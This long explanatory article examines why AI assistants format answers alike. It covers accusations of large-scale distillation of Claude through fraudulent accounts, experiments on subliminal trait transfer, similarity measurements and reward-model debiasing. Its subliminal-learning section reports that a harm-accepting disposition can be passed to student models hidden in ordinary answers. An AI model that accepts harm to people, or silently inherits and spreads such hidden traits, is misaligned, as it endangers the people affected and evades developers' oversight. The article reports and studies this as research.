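Leading developers usually forbid competitors to train on their models' answers, and since 2025 some have accused Chinese companies of doing so. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model that year, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu, 2026, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*). In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work and had adopted "new, obfuscated methods" to evade OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026).

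Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave more detail later that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The report accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a much larger campaign that it attributes to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. According to Anthropic, Alibaba converted transcripts of Claude's reasoning into SFT data for its Qwen models.

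Three US government agencies made similar accusations in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk reports that they named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax, and listed versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the claims were groundless. It called distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba hadn't answered the Global Times when *Anthropic's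 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered an earlier accusation in June.

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, request metadata and other technical signs, and that in some cases other companies confirmed its findings. It didn't release the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the accusations to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported. Still, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* notes that Anthropic's account is more specific than OpenAI's public statements.

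Even if every accusation is true, these companies' assistants may not have gotten their formatting from Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic says the campaigns mainly targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Transcripts of such work are largely code and tool calls, and may contain few of the bulleted explanations that make up the house style. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI overall. They also don't compare the formatting of any two models.

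There would have been more than enough exchanges to transfer a style. Even the 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek is about three times the size of Alpaca's dataset and 150 times the size of LIMA's. The transfer also depends on whether the exchanges included ordinary answers to ordinary questions, as some apparently did. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude, then trained on Claude's responses. If so, Claude was answering the everyday requests that assistants answer with lists and bold labels.

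Anthropic also claims that DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it grade responses against rubrics. This would have passed on Claude's judgments, but its taste in layout would have had less influence if the rubrics didn't mention presentation. Anthropic further claims that Moonshot used Claude to answer some requests to its own assistant, Kimi, and kept the exchanges for training. If so, some Kimi users were reading Claude's formatting before any model had been trained on those exchanges.

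### Traits that pass through unrelated answers

*Subliminal Learning* (2025) tested whether a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from text that doesn't display them. Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher a trait, such as a favourite animal, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a student on the rest. The student came to share the teacher's preference.

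Reliable transfer occurred mainly when teacher and student had the same base model. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. If two models start from the same weights, a small enough step of training one to imitate the other's outputs, on any text, can't move its weights further from the other's. Models from different companies usually have different base models, so this effect can't be the main explanation for their common formatting style. The style can also spread without it, because any student can learn to use bullets from text that contains them.

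Later experiments showed that the condition isn't absolute. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the number test with 16 favourite animals and 16 favourite plants, varying the amount of data. With 1,000 examples, the teacher's animal stood out from all the alternatives in only 2 of the 16 cases. With 40,000 examples, it stood out in 14. For plants, the count rose from 2 with 10,000 examples to 11 with 100,000.

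With little data, students often learned only an approximation of the teacher's preference. For example, a teacher that preferred tigers could produce a student that preferred lions. Training on many different examples worked better than repeating a small set to fill the same amount of training. Formatting might follow a similar pattern, though Dong and colleagues didn't test this. A few hundred examples could teach a student to use plenty of lists, but it might take many more to teach it which questions the teacher answers in plain paragraphs.

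In one experiment, researchers trained Google's Gemma on number sequences from a Qwen teacher told to identify itself as GPT. After 100,000 examples, GPT ranked first among the identities Gemma might claim, even though no GPT model had produced any of the training data in this experiment. An assistant's claim to be another company's product is therefore weak evidence about which model was its teacher.

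Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, used more realistic training data. They made two versions of the model Qwen3-32B, one more likely than the other to accept harm to people for the sake of a goal. They had both versions answer ordinary science and reasoning questions, kept only the correct answers, and fine-tuned smaller models on them. They then gave the smaller models scenarios in which a business goal conflicted with people's welfare.

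Students that learned from the cautious teacher made more cautious choices themselves. A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided the harmful choice in 58.7% of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 31.0% after learning from the other teacher, a gap of 27.7 points. For Granite-4.1-8B, which comes from a different company, IBM, the gap was 23.5 points. When the researchers used a Mistral model to make the two teachers, the effect was weaker, and for Granite it nearly disappeared.

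Much of the effect came from the roughly 2% of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words or formatting tokens. When Tang and Yen left those positions out of training, the gap shrank to 19.6 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions made little difference. Having another model reword the answers didn't remove the effect.

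Formatting should be much easier to remove than a hidden disposition. A developer who copies another model's answers can strip out the markdown marks with a few lines of code, or ask the rewording model for plain paragraphs. Developers whose assistants inherit the layout have presumably kept it because they like it or didn't think about it.

In another test, the students wrote their own answers and a Qwen3-32B teacher only scored them. The choice of teacher still mattered, with gaps of 7.4 points for the Qwen student and 9.1 for Granite. This supports the idea that a judge can shape a student without supplying any text. But the teacher based its scores on its own probabilities for the student's words, which contain far more information than a label saying which of two answers is better.

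Tang and Yen also ran DPO on safety data after the distillation, which roughly tests the claim that identical preference training preserves an inherited difference. They compared students of the harm-accepting teacher with students of an unmodified one. The gap in harm avoidance, measured in log-odds, fell from 0.62 to 0.52 for Qwen and from 0.73 to 0.33 for Granite, while the formula predicts no change. The difference persisted in both, but the Granite result suggests that preference training can weaken an inherited habit faster than the formula allows.

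### Copying ability without style

Developers would probably avoid another model's style if it didn't help them, and research disagrees on whether it does. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lippmann and Yang, which found that much of what small models gain from distillation comes from copying the teacher's style, including its structural formatting. In that study, a student model learned more from consistently structured answers than from a stronger model's original answers.

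Huang and colleagues found that copying another model's style can harm a model. They used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to teach programming to Qwen3-8B, a smaller model that had already learned to reason in its own way. They divided the reasoning tokens into capability tokens, such as code and numbers, and style tokens, such as "wait" and "but". In their method, the teacher writes the capability tokens and the student writes the style tokens. The table shows the share of programming problems solved on two benchmarks.

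| Training answers | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.35% | 18.75% |
| Written entirely by the teacher | 22.10% | 8.73% |
| Reasoning by the teacher, final answer by the student | 24.36% | 12.50% |
| Capability tokens by the teacher, the rest by the student | 36.69% | 25.43% |

Training on the teacher's complete answers made the student worse, while training on the divided answers made it clearly better. In the third row, the student also wrote the final answer, but its scores still fell. This helps rule out the student-written final answer as the cause of the improvement.

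The two findings may be compatible. Huang and colleagues say that a base model can usually learn a new style easily and without harm, whereas a model with an established style has to unlearn its old one. A company training a base model would then have little reason to remove the teacher's style and, according to Lippmann and Yang, may even benefit from keeping it. A company improving a finished assistant would have more reason to keep that assistant's style.

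Style in these experiments mostly means phrases that connect steps of reasoning, so the experiments don't show whether copying bullets and bold labels helps or hurts. Ngo and Chattopadhyay propose that when a service suspects a user of harvesting answers, it defend itself by switching the model to an altered style, such as dense jargon. They report that this makes the answers less useful for training. If companies adopted this defence, unauthorized copying would spread less of the house style that ordinary users see.

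Very few studies have followed formatting itself from a named teacher model to a named student. *The False Promise* did so by checking for lists, but it used the ChatGPT of 2023. A modern version wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could train three copies of one base model: one on answers from an assistant that formats heavily, one on a plainer assistant's answers to the same prompts, and one on the heavily formatted answers with the markdown removed. They could then give all three the same preference training and count lists before and after it, to see how much of the habit came from the teacher and how much the preference training added.

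## How alike the assistants are, and why

The few published counts only partly support the idea that models from different companies format their answers in much the same way. Such similarity should result if reward models, shared judges and copied answers all push assistants towards structure.

### What the counts show

Freeburg ran the most direct comparison between companies. Twelve models from five companies each wrote essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics. The models then wrote the essays again with an added instruction to use flowing paragraphs and no markdown. The table gives markdown features and em dashes per 1,000 words.

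| Model | Markdown | Markdown, with instruction | Em dashes | Em dashes, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 0 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.15 | 0 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6.03 | 0 | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o | 5.38 | 0 | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 5.36 | 0.9 | 7.51 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.47 | 0 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
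| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.06 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 0 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0 | 3.53 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five models used more than five markdown features per 1,000 words, seven used fewer than two, and none fell in between. The five models with the most markdown all come from OpenAI or Anthropic, but those companies' newest models in the test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were among the plainest. Even the highest rate is modest, about what a title and five section headings would produce in a 1,000-word essay.

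The instruction removed all the markdown from eleven models and most of it from the twelfth. All of them can write more or less plain prose when a user asks for it, so the differences between them are in what they do by default.

Em dashes were harder to remove. With the instruction, GPT-4.1 used 14% fewer and Claude Opus 4.6 used 98% fewer. Freeburg then told four models not to use em dashes, and GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words, more than the average of 3.23 in eight published essays by people. Freeburg thinks the em dash is a remnant of markdown that models keep using when formatting is banned because it is also ordinary punctuation. The table gives this some support, since markdown and em dash rates correlate at about 0.57 across the twelve models. But twelve models is a small sample, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the second-highest rate of em dashes and hardly any markdown.

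All these counts come from one independent author, who used at most ten essays per model in each condition (three for Gemini 2.5 Pro). Essay prompts also tend to elicit prose.

On ordinary questions, models agree much more about lists than about headers. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models open-ended questions from real chats, after removing any request for a particular format. They analysed at least 30 answers per model to each of 279 questions. Fifteen of the models come from five open-weight families, with one release per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. The other three are lightweight models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI.

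The researchers compared answers in pairs. Their score for each feature appears to be the share of pairs in which only one answer has it.

| Feature | Same model, same question | Different models, same question | Random pair of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 7.2% | 16.1% | 36.8% |
| Bold or italics | 7.3% | 23.5% | 32.7% |
| Headers | 8.0% | 40.4% | 50.7% |

Whether an answer contains a list depends mostly on the question. Two models differ on it in only 16% of pairs, less than half the rate for two random answers. Headers depend more on the model, since each model is consistent in whether it uses them from one attempt to the next, but two models differ nearly as often as two random answers do.

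The last column also allows a rough estimate of how common each feature is. If a share p of all answers has a feature, two random answers differ on it with probability 2p(1 − p). For headers, this gives a share of about half. For lists it gives either 24% or 76%, and for bold or italics either 21% or 79%, because p and 1 − p produce the same result. The higher figures seem more likely, since half of the answers have headers and an answer with headers usually has other formatting. If so, about three quarters of answers to ordinary questions contain a list, which readers would not guess from the essay counts. No comparable figures seem to exist for the largest assistants of late 2026.

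Qiu and colleagues also found that models have grown more alike in their use of lists. Across the five families, the average difference between models fell by 39.8% from 2024 to 2026. The difference in their use of headers rose by 8%, which could be chance.

Lists may be the main reason assistants seem interchangeable. When eight annotators rated how similar pairs of answers were in form, their ratings correlated more strongly with whether the two answers matched in using or not using a list (0.59) than with any of the other 24 measures. A reader who sees lists everywhere may well conclude that all assistants write the same way, even if only half of them use headers.

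### The same words and ideas

Some of the resemblance is in word choice rather than layout. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers, which leave no room for formatting. Nearly every model answered each of 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer accounted for at least 80% of responses. When the models could pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

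People's answers are much less uniform. In survey data from around 2004, 31% of American students named oak first when they listed trees. In the 20 categories shared by the two studies, the most common answer made up an average of 36% of people's first responses and 69% of the models' answers. The comparison isn't exact, because the students were listing as many examples as they could.

Parikh scored each model by how surprising its answers were given the other models' answers. The score for an answer is −log₂ of its share among the other models' answers, with a small correction so that an answer nobody else gave still gets a finite score. An answer that half of the other models give scores 1 bit, and one that an eighth give scores 3 bits.

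Averages ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Models from the leading American companies averaged 1.54 bits and Chinese models 1.59, while models that hobbyists and small groups had tuned for personality averaged 2.50. Heavily trained assistants from large companies gave the most similar answers. Parikh cautions that model size, release date and amount of training tend to go together, so the ranking can't show which is responsible. Part of the effect also depends on whether the model reasons before answering. In 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, the average was 1.54 bits with it on and 2.10 with it off.

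The best-known claim about similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions and compared them using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with related meanings. Identical texts score 1 on this measure. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers paired at random across questions. Some answers from different models also shared phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", which DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote in a product description.

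Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are far too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic, vocabulary and tone. They looked instead at pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers decided which ideas were different.

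In the original study, 61% of same-question pairs had a similarity above 0.8 under one sampling method, two to three times as many. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this as a real but smaller effect. However, one model wrote both answers in each of those pairs, so the 61% is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that different models agree. The lowest average similarities between different models are about what different ideas reach anyway.

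Jiang and colleagues say the random pairs only give a sense of scale and aren't a matched baseline. A proper baseline would be a set of answers written by people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot but dropped it because they suspected most participants had used a language model.

The reanalysis doesn't show that the answers are varied. In the new sample, 80.5% of the metaphors about time compared it to a river, as did 90.2% in a set of the original study's answers. Nobody has measured how often people would make the same comparison, so it is unclear whether these rates are excessive.

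This dispute is about ideas and has little bearing on formatting, because embeddings capture little about formatting. Qiu and colleagues found that embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.14 with agreement on lists and about zero with agreement on headers, so two answers can be formatted completely differently and still get a high similarity score.

### Telling the assistants apart

Programs can identify which assistant wrote an answer with high accuracy. The classifier in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* was right 97.1% of the time among five assistants from 2024, where guessing would give 20%. Markdown formatting alone was enough for 73.1% accuracy on the same task, according to *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026).

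Yet the classifier relies little on formatting. When the researchers asked four small open models for plain text, without lists or bold, its accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. With only the first token of an answer, it was still about 50% accurate.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, ran a similar test on eight more recent models from different families, including Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. With simpler methods, they identified the right model 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. After they removed the beginnings and ends of the answers, the formatting, the capitals and the punctuation, accuracy was still 67%. When they used only features of structure, layout and punctuation, it was 52%.

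Each company's models also resemble one another. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) measured how often each model uses common words, punctuation marks and formatting features. Every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was closest to another model from its own company, in every kind of text tested. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, found that models from the same company also share habits of behaviour. When users in staged conversations insisted on something false or begged for a forged doctor's note, Anthropic's models mentioned the user's feelings unusually often, and Google's models cited their own nature or rules three times as often as the average model.

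Assistants can share a formatting habit and still differ enough to tell apart. Suppose two assistants both put lists in three quarters of their answers, but one uses headers in 80% of its answers and the other in 20%. Readers would find both heavily structured, yet someone who guessed which assistant wrote an answer by checking only for headers would be right 80% of the time.

Many weak clues together can identify an assistant as well as one strong clue. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 60% of one assistant's answers and 40% of another's. Someone guessing from that phrase alone would be right 60% of the time. With 21 such clues that vary independently, a majority vote is right about 83% of the time, and with 101 clues about 98%. Real clues overlap, so a classifier needs more of them, but an answer of several hundred words contains plenty.

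Like a high skew rate, high accuracy therefore shows that a difference is consistent, not that it is large.

### Common text, copying and common targets

Assistants could share a habit because they learned from the same web text, learned from one another, or competed for approval from the same judges. Each cause would leave somewhat different traces, and researchers have looked for some of them.

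If common web text were the main cause, base models should already share the habit. For word choice, they largely do. Parikh took about six popular answers in each category and checked which one each of four base models ranked highest. The finished assistants' favourite came first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. When models are free to pick any word, their choice also changes with the language of the question. They pick "serendipity" only in English, the word for "sun" in Russian and Spanish, and the word for "cat" in Japanese and Polish, as one would expect if the preference came from the text available in each language.

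But word frequency can't explain how dominant these answers are. Parikh calculates that if models chose among the same answers in proportion to how common each word is, the top answer in a category would be chosen 12% of the time on average, not 63%. Apparently, pretraining makes one answer the most likely, and later training makes the model choose it nearly every time.

The only check of formatting in a base model is Freeburg's small Llama test, which shows that a base model can write headings and bullets but not that different base models do so equally often. Shared training text also doesn't easily explain quick changes. GPT-4.1 used more markdown in its essays than any other model and GPT-5.4 used none, though OpenAI presumably trained both on much of the same web text. Shared text doesn't easily explain why models became more alike in their use of lists within two years either, unless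 pages written by assistants had already changed the web by then.

If models learned the style mainly from one another, it should appear during supervised fine-tuning, since other models often wrote the example answers. Parikh's results fit this well. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developer published a copy from each stage, surprisal fell from 5.88 bits in the base model to 2.44 after supervised fine-tuning, and then only to 2.15 by the end of training. Some of the first drop occurs because a base model doesn't reliably answer questions.

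"Serendipity" is a clearer case. In about 200 attempts per stage, the OLMo base model never chose it, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the top choice, at 14%. The word occurs in only 395 of 2.15 million training examples. In one part of that data, a language model wrote the results for an imaginary tool that returns random words, and the most common result was "serendipity". It looks very much as if OLMo picked up the word from that model's output, although Parikh calls the evidence correlational and suggests testing this directly by training the model with and without those examples.

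Qiu and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026 the average difference between models grew by 85% for the way answers open and by 169% for the way they close. This is evidence against widespread copying as the whole explanation, because copying should also transfer incidental habits such as opening phrases. Copying could still have contributed if developers removed another model's stock phrases before training but kept its lists, or if the five model families learned from different teacher models.

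Assistants are easy to tell apart, but this is weaker evidence against copying than it seems. Modarres and colleagues examined three small models that developers had distilled from larger ones. Their classifier could tell student from teacher 75%, 78% and nearly 100% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So a model can evidently learn a great deal from another and still be distinguishable from it.

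Mistaken identifications are also only weak evidence that the Chinese companies copied Claude or GPT. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon often attributed text from earlier Kimi and Qwen models to Claude or GPT. The paper suggests that a model names a familiar company when it can't identify the real author. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed text from the same releases.

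DeepSeek's models show how much the details of training matter. V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, and both have model-written reasoning in their training history. In Parikh's census, V3-0324 scored a fairly ordinary 1.61 bits, while V3.2 scored 3.23, the third most unusual result of the 105. So neither a shared base model nor synthetic training data makes a model conventional by itself.

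The remaining explanation is that companies that never saw each other's data could arrive at the same style by aiming for high ratings from the same judges. Companies have compared their assistants on Arena, and many developers of open models reported scores on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge. Anyone can use UltraFeedback's labels, and firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI have sold human ratings to several large developers.

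A model tuned for such a target can be expected to write differently from a version that wasn't. The clearest example dates from April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that it had come second on Arena. The version on Arena was an experimental model that Meta described as optimized for conversation, and developers couldn't download it. People who compared the two versions noticed that the Arena one wrote much longer answers with many emojis. Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. Arena then tested the version Meta had released, and it placed 32nd.

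The two versions may have differed in more than style, so style alone may not explain the thirty-place difference. The emojis themselves probably won few votes, since they mattered little in Arena's own regression that month. Still, a large company found it worthwhile to tune a model for Arena's voters, and the result was a chattier assistant. The version Meta released for developers was less chatty, however, and a leaderboard shapes the style people read only if the company releases the model it tuned for the leaderboard.

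Common targets should also make assistants most alike in the features that judges reward most, but the evidence for this is mixed. Arena's voters favoured longer answers far more than any kind of formatting, yet Qiu and colleagues found that differences in length between models grew by 31.5% from 2024 to 2026. Most of the judges that Zhang and colleagues tested preferred bold text almost every time and were less consistent about lists, but today's models agree more about lists than about bold. These comparisons are loose, because the judges were small or older models and companies also limit length to save money, but they don't suggest that one shared taste determines everything.

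The timing doesn't settle the matter either. If judges are responsible, models should become more alike during preference training. Qiu and colleagues followed two series of models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through their training stages. Over the stages after supervised fine-tuning, the two became more alike in how densely they used lists but less alike in their use of headers. Both series come from the Allen Institute for AI, so this comparison can't show whether models from companies with separate data and raters become more alike.

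Jiang and colleagues found a weakness in automated judges that could help a shared style spread. They collected 25 human ratings for each answer and compared them with scores from six leading reward models. The reward models agreed with people noticeably less when the answers were about equally good. If many companies' reward models use the same feature, such as a list, to decide these close cases, their assistants will independently drift the same way. Jiang and colleagues didn't test which features decided the close cases.

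The role of shared rating firms is the hardest part to check. If it matters, assistants should format more alike when their developers buy ratings from the same firm and give similar instructions. The contracts and rating instructions are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't group the companies to compare them. A developer that switched firms could make the comparison itself by training a reward model on each firm's ratings and measuring how much each model favours lists when the content is the same.

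## What reduces the habit, and at what cost

Developers can try to reduce the formatting habit by changing the preference data, the reward model, the training objective or the instructions given to the finished assistant. Training changes affect every answer, but instructions affect only the conversations that include them.

### Deleting formatted answers

The simplest remedy is to delete every preference pair that contains the unwanted formatting. When Zhang and colleagues did this for bold text and lists, they lost 57% of their UltraFeedback pairs.

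Before the deletion, a reward model trained on this data favoured bold text in 89% of matched pairs and lists in 92.5%. These rates are higher than the 83% and 80% that the researchers got when they deliberately added biased pairs to otherwise unformatted data, even though nobody had added any to this data. Deletion lowered the rates to 49% and 52.5%. It also lowered the model's accuracy on difficult chat questions from 71.4% to 64.4% on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers.

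Deleting lists from the reward model's training data may not keep them out of the finished assistant either. In the training runs described earlier, lists became more common even with this change.

Training a reward model to correct other biases can strengthen its preference for lists. OffsetBias-RM is the reward model FsfairX trained further on data designed to correct several biases, none of them about formatting. After this training, the model's preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

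### Giving format its own score

Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping all the data and training a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format. During training, the reward model adds the two scores and uses the sum to predict which answer the judge preferred. Training also minimizes a second quantity:

|correlation of quality score with format count| − correlation of format score with format count

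The format count is the number of bold words or list items in an answer. The first term pushes the quality score to be uncorrelated with this count, and the second pushes the format score to rise with it. If judges chose some answers for their lists, the format score can account for those choices, so the quality score doesn't have to. The developer then discards the format score and trains the assistant on the quality score.

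The paper names the format score as the one kept for evaluation. This is probably a mistake, because a score trained to rise with the number of list items would favour lists in nearly every matched pair, but the reported rate is close to half.

Bold text caused a technical problem because it is rare. If 2% of answers contain bold text, about 72% of batches of 16 answers have none, and a correlation can't be computed when the count doesn't vary. The researchers therefore grouped the pairs by whether they contained the formatting and skipped the correlation term for groups without it. They call this reordering. The table shows its effect, with RewardBench accuracy in the last four columns.

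| Reward model | Favours bold | Favours lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two scores for bold, no reordering | 56.0% | not reported | 84.2% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| Two scores for bold, reordering | 54.5% | not reported | 98.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
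| Two scores for lists, reordering | not reported | 54.0% | 98.4% | 72.9% | 83.6% | 89.4% |
| Two scores for both, reordering | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Reordering nearly eliminated the preference for formatting and barely reduced accuracy. But the version of RewardBench used to measure accuracy excluded pairs where only one answer had bold text or a list, so it tests content fairly and can't show whether the corrected reward model still recognizes a useful list.

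A rate near 50% could also mean either that lists have no effect on the reward model's scores, or that they raise scores sharply for recipes and lower them sharply for personal advice. The second would be much better for users, but nothing in the method encourages it, because the correlation term counts list items without regard to the question.

The main experiments don't use the reward model to train an assistant. Zhang and colleagues did use it to re-rank eight existing models, which moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from third place to first and Llama 3 70B from second to fifth. The preference for formatting had evidently affected which assistants ranked highest, but the re-ranking doesn't show how an assistant trained on the corrected score would write.

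### Training on lists that lose

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected finished reward models by training them further on new pairs of answers. They looked for pairs in the Skywork data where neither answer had a given feature, such as list formatting. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include the feature, and kept the other answer as the winner. They did this for five features, and added ordinary examples from Arena so that the new data wouldn't differ too much from the old.

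On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often the models and people favoured a feature fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. Average RewardBench scores barely changed.

For structure alone, however, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The reward models had already favoured structured answers about as often as people did, so there was no excess to remove, and the researchers call the result overcorrection. The overall improvement came from vagueness, jargon and length.

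This could happen because the list loses in every new pair. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs where only one answer has a list, and the list wins 655 of them, as the Skywork rate implies. Adding 310 pairs where the list loses lowers its win rate to 50%. Adding 1,000 lowers it to about 33%, which would push the reward model toward penalizing lists. The real effect of each pair should be smaller, because the rewritten answer had already lost on content. But the developer must still decide how many pairs to add, and the right number depends on how much people actually like lists.

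If people slightly prefer lists, even a perfectly corrected reward model would still give them a small bonus, which optimization could amplify.

### Weakening the amplification

A developer could strengthen the KL penalty. In the running example, with lists in 20% of answers and a 55% preference for them, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 would leave lists in 27% of answers instead of 65%. But the larger β would also weaken the effect of every other preference. A reward advantage of 0.5 for accuracy would multiply an answer's odds by only 2.7, instead of 148.

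Slocum and colleagues propose a more flexible objective, Soft Preference Learning. They point out that the KL penalty combines two quantities. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. Cross-entropy is high when the policy gives answers that the reference model considers unlikely. Standard training gives both the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning gives entropy its own weight, α, and looks for the policy with the highest value of

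average reward + α × entropy(policy) − β × cross-entropy(policy, reference)

When a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, the best policy gives that answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

If α equals β, this is the standard formula. A larger α reduces the influence of both the raters' preference and the starting model.

Xiao and colleagues' preference matching drops the reference model from the objective entirely. It maximizes average reward plus entropy, so the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to e raised to its reward. This objective is Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 and β = 0. They show that, apart from terms that don't affect the result, the entropy term is the only penalty of its kind that reproduces the reward model's preferences exactly.

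The table applies these objectives to a prompt with only two possible answers, a list and a paragraph. Raters prefer the list 55% of the time.

| Objective | List share if it starts at 20% | List share if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, β = 0.1 | 65% | 97% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 58% | 85% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 52% | 58% |
| Preference matching | 55% | 55% |

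Both methods can largely undo a habit copied from another model, whereas standard preference training would preserve it. In the last two rows, the share of answers with lists ends near the raters' preference even when it starts at 80%.

The result changes when there are many possible answers, because a larger α favours whichever format the model can write in more ways. In the third row, the list share would rise from 52% to about 67% if there were twice as many equally likely lists as paragraphs. An objective designed to protect variety could therefore increase the use of lists if lists vary more than paragraphs.

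These objectives also work the same way whether raters disagree about taste or about fact. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers before training, and 90% of raters pick the correct one. Standard training at β = 0.1 would make the model give the correct answer nearly every time, while preference matching would have it give the wrong one 10% of the time. Xiao and colleagues accept that matching makes sense only for questions without a single correct answer.

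Slocum and colleagues found such a drawback when they compared 7-billion-parameter Mistral models trained with DPO to ones trained with their own method, Soft Preference Learning. DPO did best on easy and medium maths problems. On the hardest school maths problems, Soft Preference Learning was 10% better than DPO when each model had 128 attempts, though a chat assistant usually gets one. It did better because varied attempts were more likely to include a solution.

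In ordinary chat, the method produced more varied answers than DPO at comparable quality, but quality fell once α became large enough. On all nine combinations of quality and diversity measures, it gave a better trade-off than raising the sampling temperature, which is the usual way to get variety. None of these measures counted lists or bold text.

Pure preference matching failed as a way to train a chatbot. When Xiao and colleagues used it on OPT-1.3B, a small language model, the output no longer read like human language. Its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to its own words, was over 2,300, compared with about 7 with standard training. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so nearly all possible sequences are nonsense. Without a reference model, only the reward model can rule them out, and it never learned to score them.

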